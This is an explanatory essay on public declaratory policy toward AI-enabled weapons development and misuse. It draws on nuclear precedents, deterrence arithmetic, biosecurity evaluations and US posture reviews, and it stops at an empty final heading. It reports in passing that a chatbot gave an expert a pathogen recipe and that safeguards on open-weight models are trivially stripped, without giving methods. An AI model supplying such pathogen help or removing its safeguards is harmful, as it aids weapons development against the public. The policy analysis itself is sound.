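# Public declaratory policy on responses to AI-enabled weapons development and misuse

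## What declaratory policy is and what it responds to here

A declaratory policy is what a government or company says in public it will do if a stated act occurs. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where Chalmers's *Words That Matter?* uses it for public statements about when a state or alliance would consider using nuclear weapons. Governments and AI developers now make similar statements about AI-enabled weapons development and misuse. AI-enabled weapons development is work towards a weapon in which an AI system supplies knowledge, design, code or planning that the weapon's developer would otherwise have had to find elsewhere. The weapon may be biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber or conventional. Misuse is the use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause or prepare serious harm, against the provider's rules or the law. For example, a foreign minister might announce sanctions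 against any state that uses AI to design a pathogen, and a company might announce that it will close the account of anyone who tries and tell the police.

Anyone who drafts or judges a declaratory statement has to ask how far an audience can believe it when the speaker's ability to detect the act, trace it to someone and respond is partial, secret or missing.

### Statements, plans and conduct

A speaker's announced policy can differ from its internal plans, and both can differ from what it eventually does. A US president can change the public policy in one speech, but changing military plans can take years. US planning for nuclear war follows presidential guidance, and the military was still incorporating the April 2019 guidance into its plans two years later. The Department of Defense (2021) expected to finish in 2022.

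The Soviet Union is the standard example of how declaratory policy may not match military plans. In 1982 Leonid Brezhnev pledged that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, and Russia moved away from that pledge in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll 1994), which draws on East German army files opened after German unification, describes plans for an offensive across West Germany that provided for first use of nuclear weapons and listed targets. Soviet and East German forces were still rehearsing nuclear strikes in June 1990, three years after the Warsaw Pact had publicly renounced offensive plans. Boll doubts that the public position was simply a deception, since NATO was watching the exercises. The files also do not show how the leadership would have decided to release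 the weapons, so even someone who had read the secret plans could not have been sure what Moscow would do.

Episodes like this feed scepticism about declaratory policy. When the Obama administration published its nuclear review in 2010, a Hudson Institute commentary called declaratory policy the least substantive part of nuclear policy, merely symbolic compared with planning and capability. *NATO Needs a Declaratory Policy*, from the British think tank BASIC, argues that without such statements everyone else has to guess at a nuclear state's posture. The guessing would be worse for AI, because other states can count missiles and watch exercises but can see much less of an ability to trace a pathogen or spot a dangerous conversation with a chatbot.

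### Who speaks and who listens

The weight of a declaration depends partly on the speaker's authority to carry it out. Gower (2018), writing on nuclear signalling between NATO and Russia, gives most weight to statements by those with the authority to release the weapons. By the same logic, a justice ministry can credibly announce prosecutions and a treasury can credibly announce sanctions, but a hint of military force from either would carry little weight until the head of government repeated it.

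An alliance faces a further limit. NATO owns no nuclear weapons, and Chalmers points out that it therefore cannot assure other states how its members will use theirs. It can only explain what part those weapons play in the common defence. AI companies are in a similar position. Their main public statements are frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do when its models reach stated dangerous capabilities. A company can speak with authority about its own models, accounts and release dates. It cannot arrest, sanction or retaliate, and if it hints that it can, it is claiming powers that belong to states.

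The audience for AI policy is wider than in the nuclear case, where Chalmers lists potential adversaries, allies, concerned third parties and the domestic public. With AI, the speaker wants to discourage armed groups and individuals as well as hostile states. The audience also includes scientists with legitimate reasons to study pathogens, and customers who want to know when a company will read their conversations or report them. The same wording has to serve all these groups, and it will not please every one. The Arms Control Association's *Toward a Just U.S. Nuclear Declaratory Policy* describes how a policy that nearly rules out nuclear use can leave allies and domestic opponents afraid that adversaries will grow bolder. A developer that promises biologists wide access to its models can expect a similar complaint from security officials.

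### Four acts that a statement may address

The phrase "misuse of AI" can cover four different acts, and the actor able to respond changes from one to the next.

| Act | Who can respond | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a weapon with AI help | Governments; in part the AI provider and the suppliers of materials | Investigation, prosecution, sanctions, diplomatic complaint; closed accounts, refused orders |
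| Attacking with the weapon | Governments and alliances | Force, prosecution, sanctions; medical response or repair of networks |
| Misusing a commercial model | The provider first, then police and courts | Refusal, suspension, a report to the authorities; criminal charges where the law allows |
| Building a dangerous AI capability | The developer and its own government; other states only from outside | Delay, restricted release, regulation; export controls, negotiation |

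These acts overlap. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous has misused a commercial model but may be far from developing a weapon. The provider can see the request long before any government detects a laboratory. This is how Anthropic was able to disclose, in September 2026, five cases of users who hid their countries while seeking help with pathogens or toxins, as War on the Rocks reports.

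*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines misuse as the intentional use of a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. A state weapons programme that trains its own model falls outside this definition, because the model's creators intend it to be used for weapons. No provider can close the programme's account, so the response has to come from other states.

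Open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify, are another case in which no provider controls use. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, reports in the institute's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the open-weight models her team tested were close to the frontier in capability, and that stripping out their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Once such a model is released, its developer can no longer enforce anything, so it cannot keep a promise to suspend misusers, however sincere.

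Building a dangerous capability is mostly lawful and harms no one by itself, so threats of punishment are poorly suited to preventing it. Developers instead promise to take stated measures if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. A government that wants to stop a foreign developer can use export controls and negotiation, and its only other option is coercion. A researcher in AI-accelerated bioengineering, writing in War on the Rocks, dismisses bombing data centres as unrealistic and destabilising.

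Two treaties already make much of the weapons work unlawful. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Both require member states to outlaw the same activities at home. Both bans apply however the maker got the knowledge, so they also cover weapons work done with AI help.

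The chemical convention has an organisation in The Hague that collects declarations and sends inspectors, but the biological convention has no verification body. A state that suspects another of breaching the biological convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. A government that makes a statement about biological weapons development can therefore rely on firm law but has no standing inspectorate to establish the facts. No comparable ban exists for cyber weapons.

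### What AI can do for a weapon-maker in late 2026

According to a RAND commentary, in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of test tubes into a briefing next door to the White House West Wing. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was effective, but because Casagrande was an expert, it left open whether someone with less training could have used the same answers.

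Developers have since built tests that come closer to real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three from OpenAI's safety document for its model GPT-6.2, none of which involves a person working in a real laboratory. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and these are graded for accuracy and novelty. For the third, the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless stand-in organisms.

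Such scores fall well short of an estimate of real-world risk, and Turner (2026) devotes most of a preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, to the gap. Guerra says one reason for it is that information is a small step on a long path. An attacker must still get materials and do the physical work, and researchers have no good way to test the path from end to end, so they work from snapshots.

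The Active Site study of 2025, the one randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, provides some of the missing evidence. More than a hundred students and others attempted four tasks that stand in for the work of recovering a virus. One group could use large language models such as ChatGPT-5, while the other had the internet without them. A few people in each group succeeded, and according to War on the Rocks, the models did not help enough to change overall success. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

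A common explanation for results of this kind is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' transcripts and found that frequent wrong advice from the mid-2025 models was also a cause. Models from 2026 gave accurate advice more often. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current systems, but better advice may not be enough for novices to succeed, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

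Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The War on the Rocks article is less worried about beginners and holds that a trained technician must handle any AI-designed virus, but it adds that tens of thousands of workers have the training. On either view, the main concern is people who already have some laboratory experience, and the trial provides little evidence of how much AI would help them.

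Such a person might use a specialised model rather than a chatbot. Many of the pivotal design tools in biology are specialised models, which cost a fraction of what a frontier system costs to build. For one common task, designing proteins that bind to a target, the share of designs that work rose from one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025, according to a War on the Rocks article. But when a Stanford team used a specialised model to design whole viruses, having excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, only about 5 percent of the designs were viable, and those were all at least 92 percent identical to an existing virus. A drafter should notice that the makers of these tools are missing from the discussion and that statements from the large AI companies do not bind them.

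Frontier companies matter more for cyber capability, and testing is easier because an evaluator can let a model attempt an attack inside a simulated network. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tracks how long a task they can complete on their own, measured by the time it takes a human. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that this length has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, compared with about every seven months in METR's earlier, longer-term analysis. The tasks cover software engineering and machine learning as well as cybersecurity, so the estimate does not measure attack skill alone. Success on test tasks also does not show how a model would perform against an alert security team, or how much it would add to what a competent criminal or an intelligence service can already do.

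All of this concerns people who use AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own initiative.

### Why a listener might not believe it

A leader who makes a public statement gives up almost nothing at the time, but puts mostly reputation at risk. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the humiliation a leader can expect after backing out of a public commitment. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, discusses audience costs in connection with no-first-use pledges, and its author would have preferred such a pledge in an executive order rather than a declaration.

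A good reputation does not make a threat credible if the threat makes no sense to the people who hear it. In January 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer Soviet aggression at a time and place of its choosing, with any weapon it had. The policy soon became known as "massive retaliation". Paul Nitze, a former State Department planner who was present, did not find it credible. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of his career, he objected that the US near monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs had not prevented the attack on South Korea in 1950. He compared the policy to a town that cannot afford a proper police force and settles for being able to burn the whole place down.

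Nitze doubted that anyone would carry out Dulles's nuclear threat over a limited war, though nobody doubted that the United States had the bombs. With AI-enabled weapons, the first doubt is whether a state has the means to carry out its threat. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that after a biological attack, attribution (establishing whether the event was deliberate and who was responsible) may come late or remain in dispute, and that the attacker may be a non-state group or a state willing to take risks. They write that the threat of nuclear retaliation "may or may not be credible". An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to consider whether the state making the threat is willing to act on it.

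The means also have to be ready before anyone needs them. US policy on nuclear retaliation for an attack with weapons of mass destruction is deliberately vague, a practice known as calculated ambiguity. Yet the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72* makes planners responsible for having options available, and warns that forces unable to respond quickly could undermine deterrence. The equivalent preparation for AI requires a provider that keeps its records long enough, an agency with the legal power to ask for them, a laboratory that can tell an engineered pathogen from a natural one, and an official with the authority to act on the findings. Together these make up the speaker's response capability. A government may have good reasons to keep parts of it secret, but a listener then cannot tell whether those parts exist.

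## Deciding what the statement is meant to achieve

The drafter needs to decide whose behaviour the statement should change, and how, before choosing any words, because some purposes are harder to achieve than others when listeners cannot tell how much of the speaker's response capability exists. A threat of punishment depends on listeners believing that the speaker can detect a violation, attribute it and is willing to act. They need to believe much less to accept a promise that honest researchers will be left alone.

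### Purposes that get in each other's way

Statements about AI-enabled weapons are meant to deter, to reassure, or both. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of penalties after the act, while deterrence by denial aims to convince an attacker that the act will probably fail. Deterrence by resilience, the idea behind the report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, relies on containing the effects and recovering quickly. Reassurance has at least four audiences. Rivals want to know that they will be safe if they respect the stated limits, allies want protection, legitimate researchers want to continue their work, and the public wants to feel that someone is in charge.

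A sentence that works well for one of these audiences can do harm with another. The sentences in this table are invented examples.

| Hypothetical sentence | What it helps | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| "We will treat the use of AI to design a pandemic pathogen as an armed attack." | Punishment; reassurance of the public | Reassurance of vaccine researchers and of rivals with civilian programmes |
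| "Our agencies can identify anyone who misuses a model." | Punishment | Reassurance of customers and researchers who expect privacy |
| "Our hospitals and vaccines can contain any engineered outbreak." | Denial; reassurance of the public | Reassurance of rivals, who may suspect preparations to survive the speaker's own weapon |
| "We will never use AI to strike first." | Reassurance of rivals | Reassurance of allies who expect the speaker to act early in their defence |
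| "Accredited laboratories will keep full access to our models." | Reassurance of researchers | Denial, if someone inside such a laboratory has bad intentions |

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, attributes part of the difficulty of combining threats with reassurance to conflicting incentives. A state making threats gains by exaggerating how much it wants something and how hard it would fight for it, while a state offering reassurance gains by understating both. A rival that hears a threat and an assurance in the same speech therefore has reason to discount each.

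A threat nevertheless needs an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. Yoder takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the gunman then holds fire. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give anything up, so a government that threatens sanctions over a suspected weapons programme should also say what would end them.

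The right purpose also depends on why the target wants the weapon. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), an essay collection from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Yassif, Korol and Kane describe three reasons why a state might want biological weapons. It may suspect that a rival has a secret programme, it may want to carry out a covert attack it can plausibly deny, or it may want a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons. If the state already fears the speaker, a harsher threat could strengthen its case for arming, and openness about the speaker's own laboratories would probably do more good. If it is counting on deniability, the useful message is that investigators would probably trace the attack.

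### When a threat outweighs the gain

Suppose an actor is deciding whether to attack. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds and B the actor's gain if it does. Let a be the chance that the speaker blames the actor if the actor is guilty, and w the chance that the speaker blames the actor if the actor is innocent. If the speaker blames the actor, it carries out its threat with probability f. Carrying out the threat inflicts a loss of C on the actor.

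An actor that attacks can expect a gain of s·B and a punishment of a·f·C. An actor that holds back can still expect a punishment of w·f·C, because the speaker may blame it for something it did not do. The threat deters when attacking is the worse choice, which means that

s·B < (a − w)·f·C

All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and none is an estimate of any real actor's chances or gains.

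| Illustrative case | Expected gain, s·B | Expected cost, (a − w)·f·C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: s = 0.4, B = 100, a = 0.3, w = 0, f = 0.5, C = 200 | 40 | 30 | Fails |
| Harsher threat: C = 250 | 40 | 37.5 | Fails |
| Better attribution: a = 0.6, C = 200 | 40 | 60 | Deters |
| Better attribution but frequent false blame: a = 0.6, w = 0.3, C = 200 | 40 | 30 | Fails |
| Starting case with a lower chance of success: s = 0.25 | 25 | 30 | Deters |

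In the starting case the actor expects to gain 40 and lose 30, so it attacks. Raising the punishment by a quarter lifts the expected loss only to 37.5, because the actor still has a 70 percent chance of escaping blame and the speaker backs down half the time. To deter the attack through severity alone, the speaker would have to raise the punishment, C, above about 267. Doubling the chance of attribution raises the expected loss to 60, well above the expected gain. Raising the chance of follow-through, f, above two-thirds would also deter the attack.

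A more severe threat can weaken deterrence if it is less believable. Suppose the speaker doubles the punishment to 400, and the actor concludes that the chance of follow-through has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. The actor's expected loss then falls from 30 to 24. Nitze criticized massive retaliation on similar grounds.

False blame offsets the benefit of better attribution. If the chance of being punished is 0.3 for an innocent actor (w) and 0.6 for a guilty one (a), holding back only halves the risk, so it protects an actor much less than it would if only the guilty were punished. If w equals a, no punishment can deter, however severe. The history of biological weapons suggests that drafters should take this risk seriously. A study by W. Seth Carus, cited in Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, counted 44 countries suspected of pursuing such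 weapons since 1915, of which 18 probably never had a programme. The count does not measure w, because being suspected is far from being punished, but it shows how often outsiders have been wrong.

Every term in the condition refers to what the actor believes. If a government can trace six attacks in ten but keeps this secret, and attackers assume it can trace only three, it will catch attackers it could have deterred. But disclosing the ability is also risky, because a description detailed enough to convince attackers may help them avoid detection.

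An actor also has little evidence for estimating f. Yassif, Korol and Kane find no defined international mechanism for holding a state to account over biological weapons, and the chemical weapons precedents they describe are mixed. The joint UN body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria lost its mandate when Russia voted against renewing it, but at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury.

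The same condition covers weapons development if s is the chance of obtaining a working weapon and a is the chance that someone detects the work and identifies who is behind it. In both cases, the condition leaves out a good deal. It treats the actor as a single, calculating decision-maker, whereas Yassif, Korol and Kane note that bureaucratic pressures inside a large government can drive weapons development even if its leaders have not made that a goal. It ignores time, although a punishment that arrives years later may matter little to a leader who expects to be out of office by then. It treats the risk of false blame as the only drawback of holding back, which is wrong for a regime that expects to lose a war without the weapon. It also omits the possibility that an actor may give up one weapon and turn to another.

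The terms can also move together. A catastrophic attack would probably make the speaker more determined to respond, so f may rise with the scale of the harm. The condition omits the speaker's own losses, though fear of retaliation may be the reason an opponent doubts that the speaker will respond.

### Denial and its limits

In the illustrative example, lowering the chance of success was enough for deterrence, even with no improvement in attribution. This makes denial attractive wherever attribution is weak. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that technologies that came into use during the pandemic have made it easier to deter biological attacks by preventing mass damage, but that this strategy will be credible only if Americans and their leaders are united in confronting biological threats.

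The US National Defense University's Biodeterrence Framework, published in March 2026, draws on research, expert interviews and roundtable discussions. It calls for a whole-of-government approach that combines the abilities of several federal agencies. A statement that follows this advice needs all of them to agree, because the agency that would contain an outbreak is unlikely to be the one that would identify the attacker or impose sanctions.

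DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, a follow-up to the framework, call denial a cornerstone of defence but insufficient by itself against biological threats. They point out that a state can hide weapons work inside legitimate science, that an attack's effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and that attribution is often difficult. These difficulties weaken denial mainly because a defender who does not know what a rival is building cannot easily prepare against it, and may be slow to notice the attack. They also lower a, and ambiguity may raise w, so they count at least as heavily against relying on punishment as against relying on denial. The case for a broader mix of tools is therefore sound, but adding threats of punishment does not make up for poor attribution.

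Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, argues that a policy resting mainly on denial may encourage states and terrorist groups to seek biological weapons, because defences against them are generally weak. She would put more emphasis on how poorly the benefits of seeking such weapons compare with the costs. Her warning applies most strongly to a government that claims defences it does not have, because an attacker can judge those defences by how the government handled its last epidemic.

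### Signals that cost something

A speaker who intends to back down has good reason to sound determined, so listeners look for signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands with a public commitment that would bring audience costs at home if they backed out. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

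Leaders in Fearon's game-theoretic model never bluff with either kind of signal. If they send a signal and an opponent then challenges them, they respond. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely if war comes. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects.

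A government can also signal its commitment by spending money it cannot recover on attribution, such as by building a laboratory able to recognise engineered pathogens. The laboratory improves the government's chances of identifying an attacker even if no foreign government treats it as a signal.

A public promise to respond depends on an audience that can see whether the speaker kept it. If only an intelligence agency knows that someone crossed the line, the leader can drop the matter without incurring audience costs. Secret detection therefore weakens hand-tying in particular, and a speaker who relies on hand-tying needs some way to make a confirmed breach public. Once the breach is public, however, the leader may fall into the commitment trap and feel bound to carry out the threat only because it was made publicly.

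*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. Alongside tying hands and sunk costs, it uses two further categories, instalment costs and reducible costs. It lists policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models as ways of tying hands. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due in the future, as with sustained verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can offset them over time through its own conduct, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

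These examples differ greatly in strength. A policy statement constrains the speaker only if someone will notice a breach and penalize it, whereas a verification scheme has ongoing financial costs and gives other states something to check. CSET's definition of costly signals includes statements that carry a penalty only if the sender backs down, so a drafter still has to ask who would impose that penalty.

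CSET's case studies of military AI, "democratic AI" and the release of large language models show that signals can have harmful effects the sender did not intend. When the US government ties its AI policy to human rights and privacy, it sends a strong message about its values, but it risks alienating partners who do not share them and being accused of hypocrisy. Companies may also think about costs differently from governments. CSET warns that the transparency a signal needs can conflict with privacy and security. A model provider would face this conflict if it tried to prove that it can spot dangerous requests, because the most convincing proof would be real examples, which could expose its users and detection methods.

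### Promising to hold back

Yoder gives three reasons why reassuring is generally harder than threatening. First, as a state grows more powerful, its threats become more believable because it will be readier to fight, but its assurances become less believable because good behaviour under constraint is weak evidence of how it will behave without constraint. Second, cooperative gestures tend to leave even an honest state more exposed, so honest states hesitate to make them, which makes it easier for dishonest states to pass for honest. Third, an observer may not know which issue a gesture concerns. For example, a government that shares data on outbreaks may care about public health and still want a military lead in AI.

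In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of the problem, in which the United States is first to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Rivals might fear that it would then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way indefinitely across every form of power. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might attack first. The United States could lower that risk through a strategy they call restraint, which means showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

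In one formal model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B cannot tell which. B decides whether to start a preventive war, which would impose a loss of c on each side, before A gains an advantage. An aggressive A values dominance at V. Suppose A ties its hands by accepting a penalty m that applies only if it exploits the advantage. If the penalty is at least as large as everything an aggressive A would gain from dominance (V ≤ m), both types of A will hold back and B has no reason to attack. With a smaller penalty, an aggressive A would still exploit the advantage.

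Sunk costs, which can make a threat believable in Fearon's model, do not work here. An aggressive A would also willingly incur them, since avoiding a preventive war gives it the chance to dominate later. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs look more promising to Patell and Guest, because A recovers them only by keeping its word, but they would still have to be as large as what A could gain by dominating later.

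Reputation alone probably isn't enough to make an assurance credible. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country benefits, and other states may lose the power to retaliate. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, since a cost that is large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which leaders and their aims change, so an honest assurance from this year's government may not reflect the next one's intentions.

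Patell and Guest suggest measures that could begin soon, though they expect none to be enough alone. The US government could have respect for sovereignty written into the documents that define how a model should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. It could also let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons. The last measure could backfire, because new rules for such weapons might persuade rivals that they are coming. Research into making models follow their instructions is not much of a signal, since developers want it anyway.

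The stronger options are speculative. The United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that disable key American assets if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the forbidden act difficult or impossible, for example through an AI system that reliably refuses to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and rivals would need confidence that no hidden data centre was training a different model. A system that refused to help with the forbidden act might also help to build a successor without that restriction.

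Restraint becomes more feasible when rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. Reassurance then only has to keep them from choosing war, and it need not last forever if they expect to catch up. If rivals are certain of all three, Patell and Guest expect the near-term measures to fall short.

None of this has been tested in practice, and most statements on AI-enabled weapons will promise something narrower. Under the model, narrower promises should be easier to make believable. A state gives up far less by pledging not to use AI to design biological weapons than by pledging not to dominate, so a smaller penalty could be enough, and most states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Verification remains the weak point. Yassif, Korol and Kane warn that even intrusive inspections of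 a biology laboratory may not establish whether weapons work is under way.

### Attackers who do not fear punishment

Yassif, Korol and Kane apply incentives to states but doubt that incentives work on many non-state groups. They quote Lawrence Kerr's remark that the world at one time had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups, some interested only in annihilating humanity. Probably few of these groups tried to obtain a biological weapon, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted several large-scale biological attacks in the 1990s, all of which failed. Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend cutting off such groups' access to materials, equipment and expertise.

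The deterrence condition partly supports them. If B rises to 1,000 in the illustrative starting case, to represent a cult that wants catastrophe, deterrence requires a punishment above about 2,667 or, if the punishment stays at 200, a chance of success below 3 percent. A member who expects to die in the attack may give the punishment no weight, in which case threatening it would not deter them. Blocking access can still stop the attack even if it does not change the attacker's mind.

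Other people in the chain have more to lose. A firm that sells laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA earns little from one suspicious order and could lose its whole business over it. If the firm gains 2 from the sale and would lose 50 in a prosecution, its expected loss is 7.5 even with a at 0.3 and f at 0.5. These numbers are illustrative too. The calculation assumes that the firm knows what the buyer intends, and a supplier who never asks may not. A statement aimed at suppliers therefore has to cover failure to check as well as knowing help. It should also describe what counts as an adequate check, or cautious firms will turn away legitimate researchers.

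State sponsors are more like the usual targets of deterrence because they have territory, trade and diplomatic ties to lose. But investigators have to connect the attack to the group and then the group to the sponsor. If each step had an even chance of success, they would complete both only a quarter of the time. A government can rely less on tracing attacks to sponsors by announcing penalties for sheltering or equipping the group, since it may be able to prove that support before any attack.

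Attackers' expectations of success can also change. Many people with the training to misuse biology have careers and families, and nobody should assume they think like members of a doomsday cult. Some may give up if they expect to fail or get caught halfway. AI weakens this deterrent when a model supplies expertise that a group would otherwise lack. No provider can police open-weight models, so preventing their misuse depends more on checks on materials and equipment.

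Someone planning an attack alone may never read a foreign minister's statement, but will probably run into a supplier's identity check or a chatbot's refusal. A government that wants to influence such people should focus on those safeguards and describe them accurately, without publishing a list of their gaps.

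## What governments have already said

Governments did not have AI in mind when they wrote most of the threats that could apply to an AI-enabled attack. These threats name a target or a level of harm but don't specify how the attacker causes it, so they cover a pathogen whether or not it was designed with a chatbot. The government that made the threat has to establish who attacked, but not which software the attacker used. But few of these threats cover the development work that comes before an attack.

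### Nuclear threats against non-nuclear attacks

The US government sets out its nuclear declaratory policy in occasional documents called nuclear posture reviews. The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", when vital American or allied interests were at stake. It says these circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples of such attacks, which it says are not exhaustive, are attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack.

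The Obama administration's 2010 review had also used the phrase "extreme circumstances". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argues in a commentary that the sentences added in 2018 dramatically changed what could count as extreme. Those sentences still commit Washington to very little, since "would consider" and "could include" describe only an option. The passage sets no threshold for casualties or damage and does not mention AI.

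A separate assurance limits which states the threat covers. The United States promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and comply with their obligations under it. If a nuclear-armed state released an AI-designed virus in an American city, the 2018 wording would leave a nuclear response open. The assurance would rule out that response if the attacker were a state without nuclear weapons that complied with the NPT. If a terrorist group released the virus, the nuclear threat would have no obvious target unless investigators could connect the group to a state.

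In 2010 the United States reserved the right to adjust its assurance to states without nuclear weapons if the biological weapons threat grew, citing the speed of change in biotechnology. The 2018 version widened this condition to the "evolution and proliferation of non-nuclear strategic attack technologies". An AI system that made dangerous pathogens much easier to design would meet either condition. Washington could therefore withdraw the assurance because of advances in technology, even from a state that had done nothing wrong.

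The 2018 review also says potential adversaries "must understand" that the United States can identify them and hold them accountable for aggression, including new forms of it. The claim about attribution is easier to believe for a missile, which has a visible launch point, than for an outbreak that might be natural.

The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) used more restrained language. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons but kept a possible role for them in a "narrow range of contingencies" involving other attacks with strategic effect. It repeated the assurance to states without nuclear weapons and dropped the reservation about new technologies. Officials considered a no-first-use pledge and a "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons would exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. They rejected both for the time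 being because competitors were developing non-nuclear means of doing comparable damage, but they kept sole purpose as a goal.

The same document, discussing China and Russia, acknowledges that the threat of a nuclear response "may not be credible" in some circumstances and that other options might be more suitable. Governments seldom admit this about their own threats. The document does not identify the circumstances, but an AI-enabled attack of disputed origin could plausibly be one.

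Two passages in the 2022 review concern weapons development. One contains the US policy of not allowing Iran to obtain a nuclear weapon. The other includes a warning that the United States will hold North Korea's leadership responsible for any transfer of nuclear weapons "technology, material, or expertise" to any state or non-state actor. This warning is close to covering AI-enabled weapons development because a model might supply expertise. The passage on transfers specifies no penalty, although under the review a North Korean nuclear attack would result in the end of the regime.

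### Which American wording now stands

The second Trump administration has chosen to rely on the 2018 text. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal posture review and thought the first-term declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he told a conference hosted by US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, that he had no change to announce and that there was "nothing to improve" in the language on extreme circumstances. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, published these comments in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026).

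A drafter who needs the current American position should therefore quote the 2018 wording. The choice matters more for the assurance than for attacks, because only the 2018 version contains the reservation about new technologies. Liang (2026) points out in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that both reviews allow for first use of nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear strategic attack.

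The public wording is staying the same, but the plans behind it are changing. Colby's office is reviewing the guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons, a review he described as not "public-facing". Liang reports that it will recommend more limited options, probably shorter-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby argues that a president offered only catastrophic options might refuse to use any of them. By law, the administration must give Congress a summary of changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect. It doesn't have to tell other countries, so they cannot know whether any of the new options is meant for a biological or cyber attack.

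Colby also defended saying less publicly in general. He told the conference that the detailed public defence reviews of the 1990s were possible only because the United States then had no serious rival, and noted that NSC 68, the best-known American strategy paper of the early Cold War, stayed secret for a generation. His argument is reasonable for war plans but harder to apply to deterrence, which depends on what the other side believes.

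### Britain, Russia and China

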